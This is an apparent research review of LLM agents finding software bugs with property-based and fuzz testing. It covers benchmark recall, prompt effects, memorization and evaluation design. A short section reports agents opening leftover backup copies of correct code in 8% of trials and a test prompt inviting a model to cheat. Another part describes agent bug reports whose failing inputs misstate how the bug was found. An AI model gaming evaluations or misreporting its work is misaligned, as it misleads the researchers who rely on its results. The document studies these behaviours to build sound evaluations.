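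Tests could in principle trigger most of the bugs that maintainers fix, since about 79% of those bugs appear in ordinary use or with a particular input, which a generator could supply. A test based on the documentation might also reveal a missing feature that an agent reading the code would overlook, though PROBE doesn't test this.

The remaining 21% are harder to reach with generated inputs alone. About 11% need a particular environment, such as a certain operating system or version of another library. Another 7% depend on timing, concurrency or heavy load, which stress workloads are designed to test. The last 4% show up only when a person looks at the result, such as a chart with misplaced labels.

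## What share of known bugs do agents find?

The best agents find about 80% of the bugs in PBT-Bench, a benchmark of bugs that researchers put into Python libraries. The researchers chose bugs that property-based tests can catch, so the figure doesn't apply to real software. One agent found 77% of the bugs with ordinary example tests, so the 80% isn't all due to property-based testing.

### Why field trials can't measure recall

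Calculating bug recall requires a count of all the bugs present, which a field trial can't supply. For example, the totals and rejection rates that Naziri and colleagues report would be the same no matter how many bugs the agent missed. Paina and colleagues counted the bugs that maintainers later fixed, which leaves out any that nobody has noticed or fixed.

Injected bugs avoid this problem. Researchers add them to working code, so they know how many there are and what triggers each one. A newly injected bug also can't have appeared in a model's training data, although the correct code may have.

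*GBQA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs in games, uses recall as its main measure. It argues that missed bugs may reach users, while reviewers can filter out false reports efficiently. The second claim is doubtful for mature software, where expert review took Maaz and colleagues an hour per bug. High recall is much less useful if it comes with hundreds of false alarms.

### How PBT-Bench works

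Jing and colleagues injected 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries and grouped them into 100 problems. An agent based on a language model helped propose the bugs, and the researchers reviewed each one. A bug had to meet four main rules:

- It breaks a promise in the library's documentation.
- A Hypothesis test can check that promise without using files, network connections or clocks.
- It is hard to spot by briefly reading the code, and the library's own tests still pass.
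- The right input or sequence of calls triggers it every time.

The researchers also required that a generator based only on the documentation could find the bug within 200 inputs. They assigned each bug to one of three levels. The recall figures below are for agents told to write property-based tests:

| Level | What triggers the bug | Bugs | Average recall of eight models | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
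| L1 | At most one special condition on the input | 87 | 73% | 88% |
| L2 | Several conditions at once | 184 | 66% | 83% |
| L3 | Several calls or operations together | 94 | 55% | 76% |

Jing and colleagues dropped or redesigned any problem in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 both found every bug on a single try. The remaining problems are harder than a random selection would be, so recall depends partly on how strict this filter was. The filter also puts those two models at a slight disadvantage, because at least one of them had missed a bug in every remaining problem.

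The agent receives the faulty library, its documentation and its existing tests, and has an hour to write new tests. For each bug, a scoring program runs every new test twice, first with all the library's bugs in place and then with only that bug removed. The bug counts as found if at least one test fails the first time and passes the second. A test with a wrong expected result fails both times, so it doesn't count as finding the bug.

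Under this method, a broad test that catches two bugs may count as finding neither, because the test still fails when only one of them is removed. Jing and colleagues limited this by giving each bug its own triggering inputs and asking for one property per test. The method also doesn't penalize wrong tests, so the recall figures don't show how many false alarms a developer would have to read.

### Recall with and without property-based tests

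Jing and colleagues gave the agents one of two prompts. The property-testing prompt requires Hypothesis, describes useful kinds of properties and asks for at least five tests that together cover the documentation. The open-ended prompt doesn't mention property-based testing and asks for a test that fails now and would pass once someone fixed the library.

The study first tested eight models, running each problem three times with each prompt. A revised version added Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

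| Model | Property-testing prompt | Open-ended prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.4% | 76.7% | +6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 39.3% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 78.0% | 53.5% | +24.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.1% | 66.6% | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8% | 56.2% | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.0% | 64.2% | −3.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 58.1% | 37.8% | +20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.3% | 31.4% | +22.9 |
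| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.1% | 50.1% | −8.0 |

Agents given the open-ended prompt all wrote ordinary tests with hand-picked inputs instead of using Hypothesis, and Sonnet 4.6 still found 76.7% of the bugs. This is surprising because Jing and colleagues designed the bugs so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them. But an agent with this prompt can read the source code, suspect a particular line and pick an input that exposes the bug. Agents can therefore find many of this benchmark's bugs without random search.

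Sonnet's gain of 6.7 points from property-based testing has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.4 points. The gain also depends on the wording of the prompts. The researchers tried two rewordings of each prompt and ran each rewording once. Recall ranged from 65% to 79% with the open-ended versions and from 76% to 84% with the property-testing versions. Depending on which two prompts are compared, property-based testing could look anywhere from 2.5 points worse to 19 points better.

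The property-testing prompt did make Sonnet more thorough. It found every bug in 67% of the problems, compared with 43% with the open-ended prompt.

Opus 4.8 did badly with the open-ended prompt because it stopped too soon. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. It wrote an average of two tests per problem, compared with 22 when told to write property-based tests. Opus 4.8 was told in the open-ended prompt that there might be more than one issue and that it should write tests for as many as possible, but it mostly did not do so.

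### Which instructions made the difference?

Jing and colleagues also tried a shorter version of the property-testing prompt. It still required Hypothesis and told the agent to cover the specification instead of looking for one bug. It left out the list of property types, the target of five tests and the step-by-step template.

| Model | Open-ended prompt | Shorter prompt | Full property-testing prompt |
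|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.1% | 49.6% | 60.9% |

Some figures differ from the previous table because they cover only problems with results for all three prompts. For Sonnet, neither step makes a statistically significant difference.

Opus 4.8 got nearly all of its gain from the shorter prompt, so it didn't need advice on which properties to test. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained another 6.7 points from that advice. DeepSeek's drop with the shorter prompt is misleading, because the model failed to produce a test file in 22% of those trials. On the 42 problems where it always produced a file, its recall rose from 59% to 62% with the shorter prompt and to 71% with the full prompt.

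The experiment can't show whether Opus 4.8 improved because it used Hypothesis or because it tried to cover the whole specification, since the shorter prompt introduced both. Separating the two effects would require a prompt for ordinary tests of the whole specification. Jing and colleagues think the broader goal probably mattered more, and the other results support this. With the open-ended prompt, Opus 4.8 found about 1.3 bugs per problem with only two tests, while Sonnet typically wrote eight tests and found about 2.8. Opus 4.8 might well have found many more bugs with ordinary tests if it had written more of them.

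### How tests miss a bug

The researchers sampled 320 cases where one of the original eight models wrote a test file but missed a bug. A program classified the cases from patterns in the code and the test results, so some labels may be wrong.

| Why the tests missed the bug | Open-ended prompt | Property-testing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected result | 59% | 21% |
| A few fixed inputs, none of which triggers the bug | 32% | 0% |
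| `assume()` discards the triggering inputs | 0% | 31% |
| The generator has the wrong range | 0% | 31% |
| The test uses the faulty library to check itself | 8% | 14% |
| Other | 1% | 4% |

In real use, a test with a wrong expected result would raise a false alarm as well as miss the bug. Property-based tests had this problem less often, probably because the test writer doesn't have to work out the expected result for each input.

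A generator can miss a bug because its range of values is too narrow or too wide. One generator excluded the control characters needed to trigger the bug. Another drew a cache entry's expiry time from all integers, so it would almost never produce the particular boundary values at which the bug appeared. Removing all limits from a generator is therefore not enough in general, because the generator also has to produce many values near the boundaries that the documentation describes.

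Sonnet 4.6 misused `assume()` when testing a library of sorted lists. The bug affected lookups of values already in the list, but the test contained the line `assume(query not in sl)`, which skips exactly those lookups. The following test is a made-up example with the same flaw:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers())
def test_position(values, query):
    sl = SortedList(values)
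    assume(query not in sl)
    i = sl.bisect_left(query)
    assert all(v < query for v in sl[:i])
    assert all(v >= query for v in sl[i:])
```

`bisect_left` returns the position where a new value should be inserted, before any equal values. Suppose a bug makes it return the position after them. For the list [3] and the query 3, it would return 1 instead of 0, and the first assertion would fail. But `assume()` skips this input. When the query isn't in the list, both positions are the same, so the test passes however long it runs.

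An agent might add the `assume()` line because the right answer is simpler when there are no equal values. Deleting the line might not be enough, since a random integer seldom matches one in the list. A better generator would take some of its queries from the list. Jing and colleagues suggest warning agents not to skip inputs that look suspicious, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

### Would several models find the rest?

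Jing and colleagues combined the results of 16 configurations, pairing each of the eight original models with both prompts. They counted a bug as reliably found if at least one configuration found it in two of its three runs. Sonnet with the property-testing prompt reliably found 317 of the 365 bugs (86.8%), and the 16 configurations together found 363 (99.5%).

Most of the improvement came from using the same model with a different prompt. Sonnet's open-ended runs added 30 of the 46 extra bugs, and the other seven models together added only 16. Opus 4.8 added none. Sonnet cost about $2.10 per problem with the property-testing prompt and $1.03 with the open-ended one, so trying both prompts is a sensible first step for a developer with a limited budget.

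The 99.5% overstates how well the models complement one another, because 16 configurations also get 16 chances. Suppose each has a 30% chance of finding a certain bug in any one run. The chance that a given configuration finds it at least twice in three runs is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

The chance that at least one of the 16 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.216)^16 = 98%

So a bug that every configuration usually misses would still almost certainly count as found. A fairer comparison would give Sonnet alone the same 48 runs.

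One of the two remaining bugs is in bidict, a library for dictionaries that work in both directions. Updating `{1: "a"}` with `{2: "b"}` should produce a dictionary with both entries. The bug drops the first entry, but only when the second dictionary is also a bidict. About 70% of inputs trigger the bug once a test makes that call, so ten inputs would almost certainly reveal it. The agents missed it because their tests rarely made that call. The other bug occurs only with an unusual configuration file in which one table is split into three or more separate pieces.

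### Could the agents have cheated?

An early version of the benchmark sometimes left backup copies of the library's original files where agents could read them. Agents opened these copies in 383 of 4,800 trials (8%). Jing and colleagues repeated the affected sets of trials, 672 in all, and found no detectable effect on recall. They also ran 30 trials with a prompt that explicitly invited Sonnet to cheat, and found no signs of tricks such as checking the library's version.

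Agents in the main trials could install packages, so they could perhaps have downloaded a clean copy of the library and compared it with the buggy one. This probably didn't matter much, since Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code still found 78.6% of the bugs with the network blocked.

A fault in the test setup also cut short 23 of the 400 trials of Opus 4.8 with the property-testing prompt. The researchers excluded those 23 trials. Counting them as complete failures would lower the model's recall with that prompt from 81.2% to 76.5%.

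### Newer models on whole programs

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested newer models on a broader task. The agent receives a detailed specification of a command-line program, but not its code, and writes a complete test suite. The benchmark has 165 programs, with an average of 74 injected faults each. Claude Opus 5 caught 55.5% of the faults at $10.56 per program, and GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1% at $2.18.

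The suites mostly missed faults that appear only with a particular combination of inputs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol missed a fault that made a search command ignore the second file it received, because it tested the command with only one file. Wrong expected results were no longer the main problem, since 96% of Opus 5's tests passed on the correct program.

Combining models also helped less than on PBT-Bench. Opus 5 alone caught 54% of all the faults, and adding suites from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%. But each model contributed only one suite per program, while PBT-Bench's total drew on 48 runs.

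Recall depends heavily on good documentation. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their own specifications with the developers' documentation for 30 of the programs, the share of faults that GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Jing and colleagues chose well-documented libraries, so recall could be much lower on software with brief or incomplete documentation.

### Real crashes with a ready-made harness

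*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark of 77 verified vulnerabilities from 43 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java. The model receives the source code and a working fuzz harness but no description of the bug. It has 100 turns and 30 minutes to write inputs that crash the program in as many different ways as possible.

| Model | Targets crashed, out of 77 | Median turns used | Total cost |
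|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 (78%) | 51 | $193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 (65%) | 100 | $253 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 (45%) | 100 | $43 |

These percentages are upper limits on recall. Any crash outside the harness counts if it recurs in three runs, even if it comes from a different bug than the verified one. Sheng and colleagues chose this rule because models often found other bugs, which a stricter rule would exclude. They identify crashes by error type and up to three function names, so one bug can count as several crashes.

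Opus 4.8 stopped early here too, although it was instructed to continue until certain that no bugs remained. On the easier targets, Sonnet kept going and scored slightly higher. Thirteen of the targets were not crashed by any model. Sonnet crashed four that Opus 4.8 didn't, and Haiku added none.

The benchmark shows that models can often work out a crashing input from the source code. It doesn't measure how well they write harnesses or use a fuzzer, because they submit inputs one at a time and can't run a fuzzer on the graded program. The harness also shows the model where to look. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks relying on fuzzing harnesses don't faithfully represent real bug hunting. Agents had also already found some of the 77 bugs, which came from Sheng's group's own AI tools.

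### What injected bugs can't show about real ones

Jing and colleagues write that success on PBT-Bench isn't evidence that an agent can find bugs in real software. They matched only a handful of the benchmark's 365 bugs to real ones.

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many injected bugs but none of the 50 known real bugs in the same programs. The injected bugs tended to lie close to code that the fuzzers reached easily. PBT-Bench places its bugs at least two calls below the public functions, which should reduce this problem, but nobody has measured by how much. Bugs proposed by language models may also differ from real ones in other ways, a weakness that Wang and Deng (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, note in existing methods.

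Recall was much lower in Liu, Luo and colleagues' *TestExplora* (2026), which uses real bugs that developers fixed in 482 Python projects. As in PBT-Bench, the model has to find the bug by comparing the code with documentation. The best agent exposed 17% of the bugs in one attempt and 30% within five attempts. The models date from 2025 and are weaker, which explains part of the difference. PBT-Bench also excludes bugs that depend on files, networks or other parts of a system, as many real bugs do.

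Injected bugs are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many real bugs a model will find. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) tested 11 models on real Java bugs. Models whose tests caught more injected bugs also caught more real ones, with a correlation of 0.86. But that correlation is for tests the models wrote after seeing the correct code, which an agent searching for unknown bugs doesn't have.

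In one case, the faulty code misled the model. A Java function should have returned true for two texts with the same characters, even if they were stored in different types of object, but the faulty version returned false in that case. The model wrote a test requiring true after reading the correct code and one requiring false after reading the faulty code.

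## How can a study tell whether the tool or the agent's prior knowledge found a bug?

Researchers can tell whether the tool or the agent's prior knowledge found a bug only by comparing runs that differ in what the agent knew or in how its tests ran. A single discovery is rarely enough, because finding a bug takes several steps and each can depend on either the tool or prior knowledge. Some studies control well for agents remembering a bug, but few have measured how much the tool's search adds.

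### Four steps to a bug

Finding a bug means choosing where to look, choosing a property, reaching an input or a timing that violates it, and recognizing the violation as a bug. The credit for each step can belong to the tool's search, the agent's general knowledge, its memory of this particular bug, or a hint from a person:

| Step | Tool's search | General knowledge | Memory of the bug | Human hint |
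|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Returns to rare states or new code | Date code often fails around leap years | Recalls the faulty function | The prompt names a subsystem |
| Property | Supplies only fixed checks, such as "does not crash" | A sample from the Wald distribution is never negative | Asserts exactly what the bug violates | The prompt states the property |
| Input or timing | Tries many inputs or thread orders | Includes empty strings and values near limits | Types in the known trigger | The prompt contains a failing example |
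| Recognition | Reports a failed assertion or crash | Judges that the failure is a real fault | Knows that maintainers accepted it | A researcher reviews the failure |

Most discoveries mix these sources. For the `nth_value` bug in PostgreSQL, the researchers named the feature, and the agent proposed comparing the function with `array_agg`. Hypothesis then generated the failing table, which was easy to find because the agent's generator made tied rows common. That last step therefore depended on both the search and the agent's knowledge.

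An agent's general knowledge, such as what the Wald distribution is, is part of the method because the agent can use it again on the next library and it is available to everyone who uses the same model. Memory of a specific bug helps only with that bug, which someone has already found. If an agent reports 20 real bugs and remembered 8 of them, only the other 12 are evidence of how many unknown bugs it would find.

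Some cases fall in between, and a useful test for them is whether a person looking for an unreported bug could have had the same information. Park and Yun gave their agent reports of old V8 bugs so that it would look for similar ones. This passes the test because anyone searching V8 for new bugs could use those reports. A prompt that names a subsystem fails if its author chose the subsystem because of a report of the bug the agent is meant to find.

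Counting properties by source understates the role of general knowledge. Naziri and colleagues attribute under 1% of properties to it, but their labels record only which document or code states the property. The cronie test that writes 1,000 settings counts as documented, although the manual doesn't suggest writing that many.

### When the agent sees the bug first

An agent that reads the source code may notice a faulty line and write a property-based test just to confirm the fault. The test is still useful, since it shows that the fault is real, but random search didn't find the bug.

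Some of the reports that Maaz and colleagues published look like this. Under the report template, the agent should include the test that led to the discovery and the smallest failing input that Hypothesis reported. For `item_hash`, the agent gave the failing input as any two different lists, "e.g., [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6]". Hypothesis would have reported one specific pair, probably a simpler one. The agent also wrote in a comment inside the test that all lists have the same hash, so it understood the fault when it wrote that version. In the report on the missing parenthesis in tokenizers, it likewise gave the failing input as any non-empty list.

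By contrast, the report on `slice_dictionary` contains a failing input, `{'0': 0, '00': 0}` with a chunk size of one, that looks like something Hypothesis would produce by shrinking. The test therefore almost certainly ran and failed, though the agent might have spotted the mistake beforehand.

The NumPy report is harder to interpret. Its generator only draws means of 100 million or more, so the agent already suspected large values when it wrote the generator. An earlier, broader test may have led it to suspect them, or it may have reasoned that rounding errors grow with the mean. Agents write these reports at the end of a session, so only the transcript can show whether the test or the reasoning came first.

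A study can also measure how much work the search had to do. If a share p of the generator's inputs trigger a bug, one input finds it with probability p. The additional chance from trying n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n − p

Running 100 random inputs instead of one raises the chance of finding a bug by only 10 percentage points if 90% of inputs trigger it, since almost any example would have found it. The gain is 62 points if 1% of inputs trigger the bug, but only one point at 0.01%, where 100 inputs are too few. Nearly every pair of different lists triggers the `item_hash` bug, so random search added almost nothing there. Reporting how many inputs each test ran before it first failed would reveal such cases with little extra work.

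A study can also keep the agent from reading the code. Jing and colleagues used a property-testing prompt with an instruction not to read the source while working out properties from the documentation, but the agent still had the files and could ignore the instruction. Egashira and colleagues withheld the code entirely, which is more reliable but also prevents the agent from reading callers to learn which inputs are valid.

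### How knowledge of a bug gets in

An agent can learn about a particular bug in several ways, and each needs its own control:

| Route | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model has seen the bug report or the fix | Use a bug newer than the model |
| Prompt | The user describes the bug or its location | Publish the prompt and name only a broad target |
| Git history | A later commit contains the fix | Remove the history |
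| Web access | The agent opens the project's issue tracker | Block all connections except the one to the model |
| Leftover files | A backup copy contains the correct code | Clean the working directory |
| Choice of targets | Researchers pick features that have had bugs | Choose features at random |

Access to git history and the web can raise an agent's score substantially. Jain reports that on a benchmark of real bugs to fix, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the coding-tool company Cursor sealed the history and restricted the web.

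Hints left in a project's files are easy to overlook, and an agent working offline would still see them. They can include backup copies, as in the early version of PBT-Bench, comments such as "this fails for empty input", and tests marked as known failures. They are fair to use in practice, because any future user would have them too, but the developers already knew about a bug found this way.

### How much do models remember?

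Most evidence on memorization comes from benchmarks in which a model fixes a known bug. The best-known, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real GitHub issues. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it.

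To measure how common such prior knowledge is, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, revealed each issue's description to a model piece by piece, without the code, and human experts checked whether the model supplied details it hadn't been given. Each model did so for more than 65% of the issues. However, naming the affected file counted as such a detail, and a model that knows a project well could guess the file without having seen the bug. For more than 18% of the issues, the models recalled specific lines of the fix or details of its tests, which are much harder to guess.

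Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. To check whether the disguise had just made the tasks harder, they repeated the experiment on issues created after the models' release. The success rate on those issues stayed about the same, although the agents needed more steps. Familiarity with the original code therefore explains much of the drop.

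A model can also learn a fix without seeing the bug report. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that training data usually includes recent copies of a project, which contain the corrected code. Across six benchmarks, more than half of the fixes were still present in later copies. Their tool looks for signs that a model was trained on a project, then checks whether the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff.

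When Wu and colleagues removed the tasks their tool flagged, the ten best entries on two benchmarks lost more than 20% of their original success rate on medium-difficulty tasks. The loss shrank from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models. They take this as a sign that newer models generalize better. Memory may not explain the whole loss, because the remaining tasks are mostly those whose fixes developers later replaced, and these may have been harder to begin with.

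Comparing a model's answer with the original fix is a weaker check. Wu and colleagues note that a model can work out the same fix independently, or remember the idea and write it differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of other coding tasks, compared successful solutions with the original code and found too little overlap for the solutions to have been copied verbatim. The models could still have remembered the approach, and the paper acknowledges that the result doesn't prove they hadn't seen the code.

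Models tend to have memorized more of the older benchmarks. According to *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024), one early model reproduced 82% of the five-token sequences tested from Defects4J, a long-established set of Java bugs. Nearly all the models showed less sign of memorization on newer benchmarks. SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench continually add recent issues to address this problem, but Chen and colleagues consider them too small and narrow to represent all real issues.

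None of these results measures the effect on bug hunting. The effect is probably smaller there, because an issue description can prompt a model's memory of the fix, while an agent looking for unknown bugs may receive only a function name.

### The knowledge-cutoff rule

Naziri and colleagues closed most of these routes. They gave the agent only a feature's name, such as `jax.numpy.histogram`, and a harness if the program needed one, with no Git history or web access. To account for training data, they used the models' knowledge cutoffs, May 2026 for Claude Opus 5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8.

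If Opus 5 found a bug that someone had reported before May 2026, the researchers gave the same feature to Opus 4.8 in a separate session. They counted the bug only if Opus 4.8 found it too and the first public report came after January 2026. The rule gives these results for a confirmed bug:

| First public report | Does Opus 4.8 find it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None before the session | Not needed | New bug |
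| June 2026, before the session | Not needed | Duplicate |
| March 2026 | Yes | Duplicate |
| March 2026 | No | Set aside |
| November 2025 | Either | Set aside |

The rule is strict because Opus 4.8 is a weaker model, and any agent can miss a bug in one session that it would find in another. If Opus 4.8 had a 60% chance of finding a bug without remembering it, the rule would set that bug aside 40% of the time. Naziri and colleagues don't report how many bugs they set aside.

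The 44 duplicates are useful evidence because someone outside the study noticed each bug independently and, if the cutoffs are accurate, the agent found it without having seen the report. They also show that the agent often found bugs after someone else had reported them.

A study could also use duplicates to measure recall on real software. Naziri and colleagues don't say how many bugs people reported in the tested features after the cutoff, but if the total were 200, the 44 duplicates would mean a recall of 22%.

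### What the rule misses

The cutoff dates are uncertain because Naziri and colleagues call the same date both a knowledge cutoff and a training cutoff, though the two can differ, and because a company may add newer material late in training. This matters more for the 44 duplicates than for the 65 new bugs, because the researchers knew of no earlier reports of the new ones.

Someone may also have described a bug on a forum or in a chat without filing a report, and that text could be in the training data. Private reports are unlikely to reach a model, but they mean that the maintainers may already know about a bug the study counts as new.

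The most important gap is that the researchers chose some of the features from pull requests that had fixed earlier bugs. Those bugs count only if they still occur in the newest version. But bugs often cluster, so naming a feature that recently needed a fix can hint at where to look.

In the comparison of the two test-writing tools, 300 features picked at random, nearly all straight from the documentation, led to 30 reports, or 0.10 per feature. The bug-hunting sessions produced the other 150 reports from at most 742 features, or at least 0.20 per feature. The choice of features may explain part of this difference, but this is a rough check because the bug-hunting sessions were also longer, ran their tests for longer, and mostly used older versions of programs. Reporting the yield separately for each source of features would give a clearer answer.

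Maaz and colleagues had fewer controls. Their agents had internet access, so they could have read existing bug reports.

Maaz and colleagues don't describe checking whether anyone had already reported the bugs. At least one report, on `LookupDict`, repeated an earlier complaint. The 56% validity rate measures how often the agent was right, but the share of bugs that were new is unknown.

### Other controls

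If researchers invent a bug and inject it into a library, the model can't remember a report of it, but it may remember the correct code. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models often memorize code verbatim. A model that remembers the original library could notice the injected bug by comparing the two versions, which it couldn't do with a bug that has always been in the code.

Injected bugs can also resemble old ones. One bug in PBT-Bench undoes a past fix in the configuration library tomlkit, so the failing example from the original issue fails again. Models could have seen that issue in training, but this is one of the two bugs that no combination of model and prompt found reliably. A model therefore won't necessarily use information that was available in training.

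Published benchmarks can enter the training data of later models. Jing and colleagues put a unique marker string in every problem file so that companies can filter the files out, but this works only if the companies use the marker to filter.

A study must keep details of the bug out of the prompt, but the model may still remember the bug from training. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on six known bugs in operating systems and the video software FFmpeg. They withheld all identifiers, dates and descriptions of the fault and blocked internet access, but they gave the models the file that contained the bug. The models could read code but couldn't search for the bug by running many inputs.

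Only six of 54 attempts found the intended bug, and four of those six were for the same FreeBSD bug, in which the faulty copy operation was plainly visible. GPT-5.5 made five of the six successful attempts. The other came from a model that the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7, although the listed identifier belongs to the older Opus 4. The models usually chose another plausible flaw in the file, so knowing where to look was rarely enough to find these bugs.

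A model trained before a bug was reported is less likely to remember the bug, but it may also be weaker than a newer model. Testing both models on bugs reported after both training cutoffs helps separate memory from ability. Suppose the newer model finds 30% of these bugs and the older one finds 20%, while on bugs reported between the two cutoffs they find 45% and 20%. The newer model's lead grows from 10 points to 25, and the extra 15 points would suggest memory. This comparison works only if the two groups of bugs are equally hard.

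Running the same test on the fixed version, as in the SQLite experiment, helps rule out a false alarm, but a test written by an agent that already knew about the bug would also pass there.

A study can measure what the tool adds by running the same agent without it. However, changing the instructions can also change how thoroughly the agent works, as it did for Opus 4.8 on PBT-Bench. Keeping the tests the same and changing only how they run gives a cleaner comparison. A study can also give the tool a plain workload written by someone who knows nothing about the bug. If the tool also finds the bug with that workload, neither memory nor a hint was necessary.

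### A two-by-two design

One experiment can combine the last two ideas. Suppose researchers choose a known timing bug in a database and a model trained before anyone reported the bug. They run 200 sessions, giving the agent the bug report in half of them and only the database's name in the other half. Each session produces one workload.

The researchers then run every workload twice, with the same amount of processor time. One run uses a platform that guides the search toward rare states, and the other uses an ordinary computer. The following results are invented:

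| Share of workloads that trigger the bug | Plain execution | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed agent | 2% | 9% |
| Informed agent | 20% | 90% |

Across the rows, guided search adds 7 percentage points for the uninformed agent and 70 for the informed one. Down the columns, the information adds 18 points with plain execution and 81 with guided search.

From a baseline success rate of 2%, the search alone adds 7 percentage points and the information alone adds 18, but together they add 88. The other 63 points come only from combining the two, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Ratios describe the results better in this example, since the search multiplies the success rate by 4.5 and the information multiplies it by 10.

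The reason is that two things must happen. The agent has to write a suitable workload, with probability w, and the execution has to trigger the bug under that workload, with probability s. If unsuitable workloads never trigger the bug, the chance of finding it is

w × s

In the example, the informed agent always writes a suitable workload, so w is 1 and its results show s directly. The uninformed agent writes one only 10% of the time.

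An experiment with only an informed agent and guided search, like Sverre's SQLite test, fills just the bottom-right cell. It can show that s is high, but it says almost nothing about w:

| Chance that an uninformed agent writes a suitable workload | Informed agent, guided search | Uninformed agent, guided search | At least one success in 20 uninformed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 45% | Over 99.9% |
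| 10% | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 17% |

The informed agent does equally well in every row, while the uninformed agent's success rate varies by a factor of 50. The informed result is therefore only an upper limit on what an uninformed agent could achieve. The last column shows that repeated sessions can make up for a low success rate, but its figures hold only if the sessions are independent. Sessions with the same model may keep producing similar workloads, which would make repetition less useful.

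A real experiment would also need a third group of agents, told only which subsystem to test, to measure how much of the benefit comes from knowing the location. It should cover many bugs, chosen before anyone knows which ones the tool can trigger. Even with 100 sessions per group, estimates of rare success rates would be imprecise. Nine successes in 100, for example, are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%.

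The same design works for property-based tests. Plain execution could run each test on a few hand-picked inputs, and the search would use Hypothesis to run it on the usual 100 or more generated inputs.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can judge where the credit belongs if the report on a bug or a bug hunt includes the following:

- The exact prompt, with any feature, file or subsystem it names
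- How the researchers chose the targets, and whether past bugs influenced the choice
- Whether anyone involved knew about the bug before the agent wrote the test
- The model's version and knowledge cutoff, and the date of the earliest public mention of each bug
- What the agent could access, including the web, Git history, old issues and leftover files, and whether it tried to look anything up
- How the researchers searched for earlier reports, and how many bugs they counted as duplicates or set aside
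- The number of sessions, including those that found nothing
- The session transcripts, which show whether the agent described the bug before a test failed
- How many inputs or how much processor time the first failure took, and how the same test did under plain execution
- The result on the fixed version, with the length of that run
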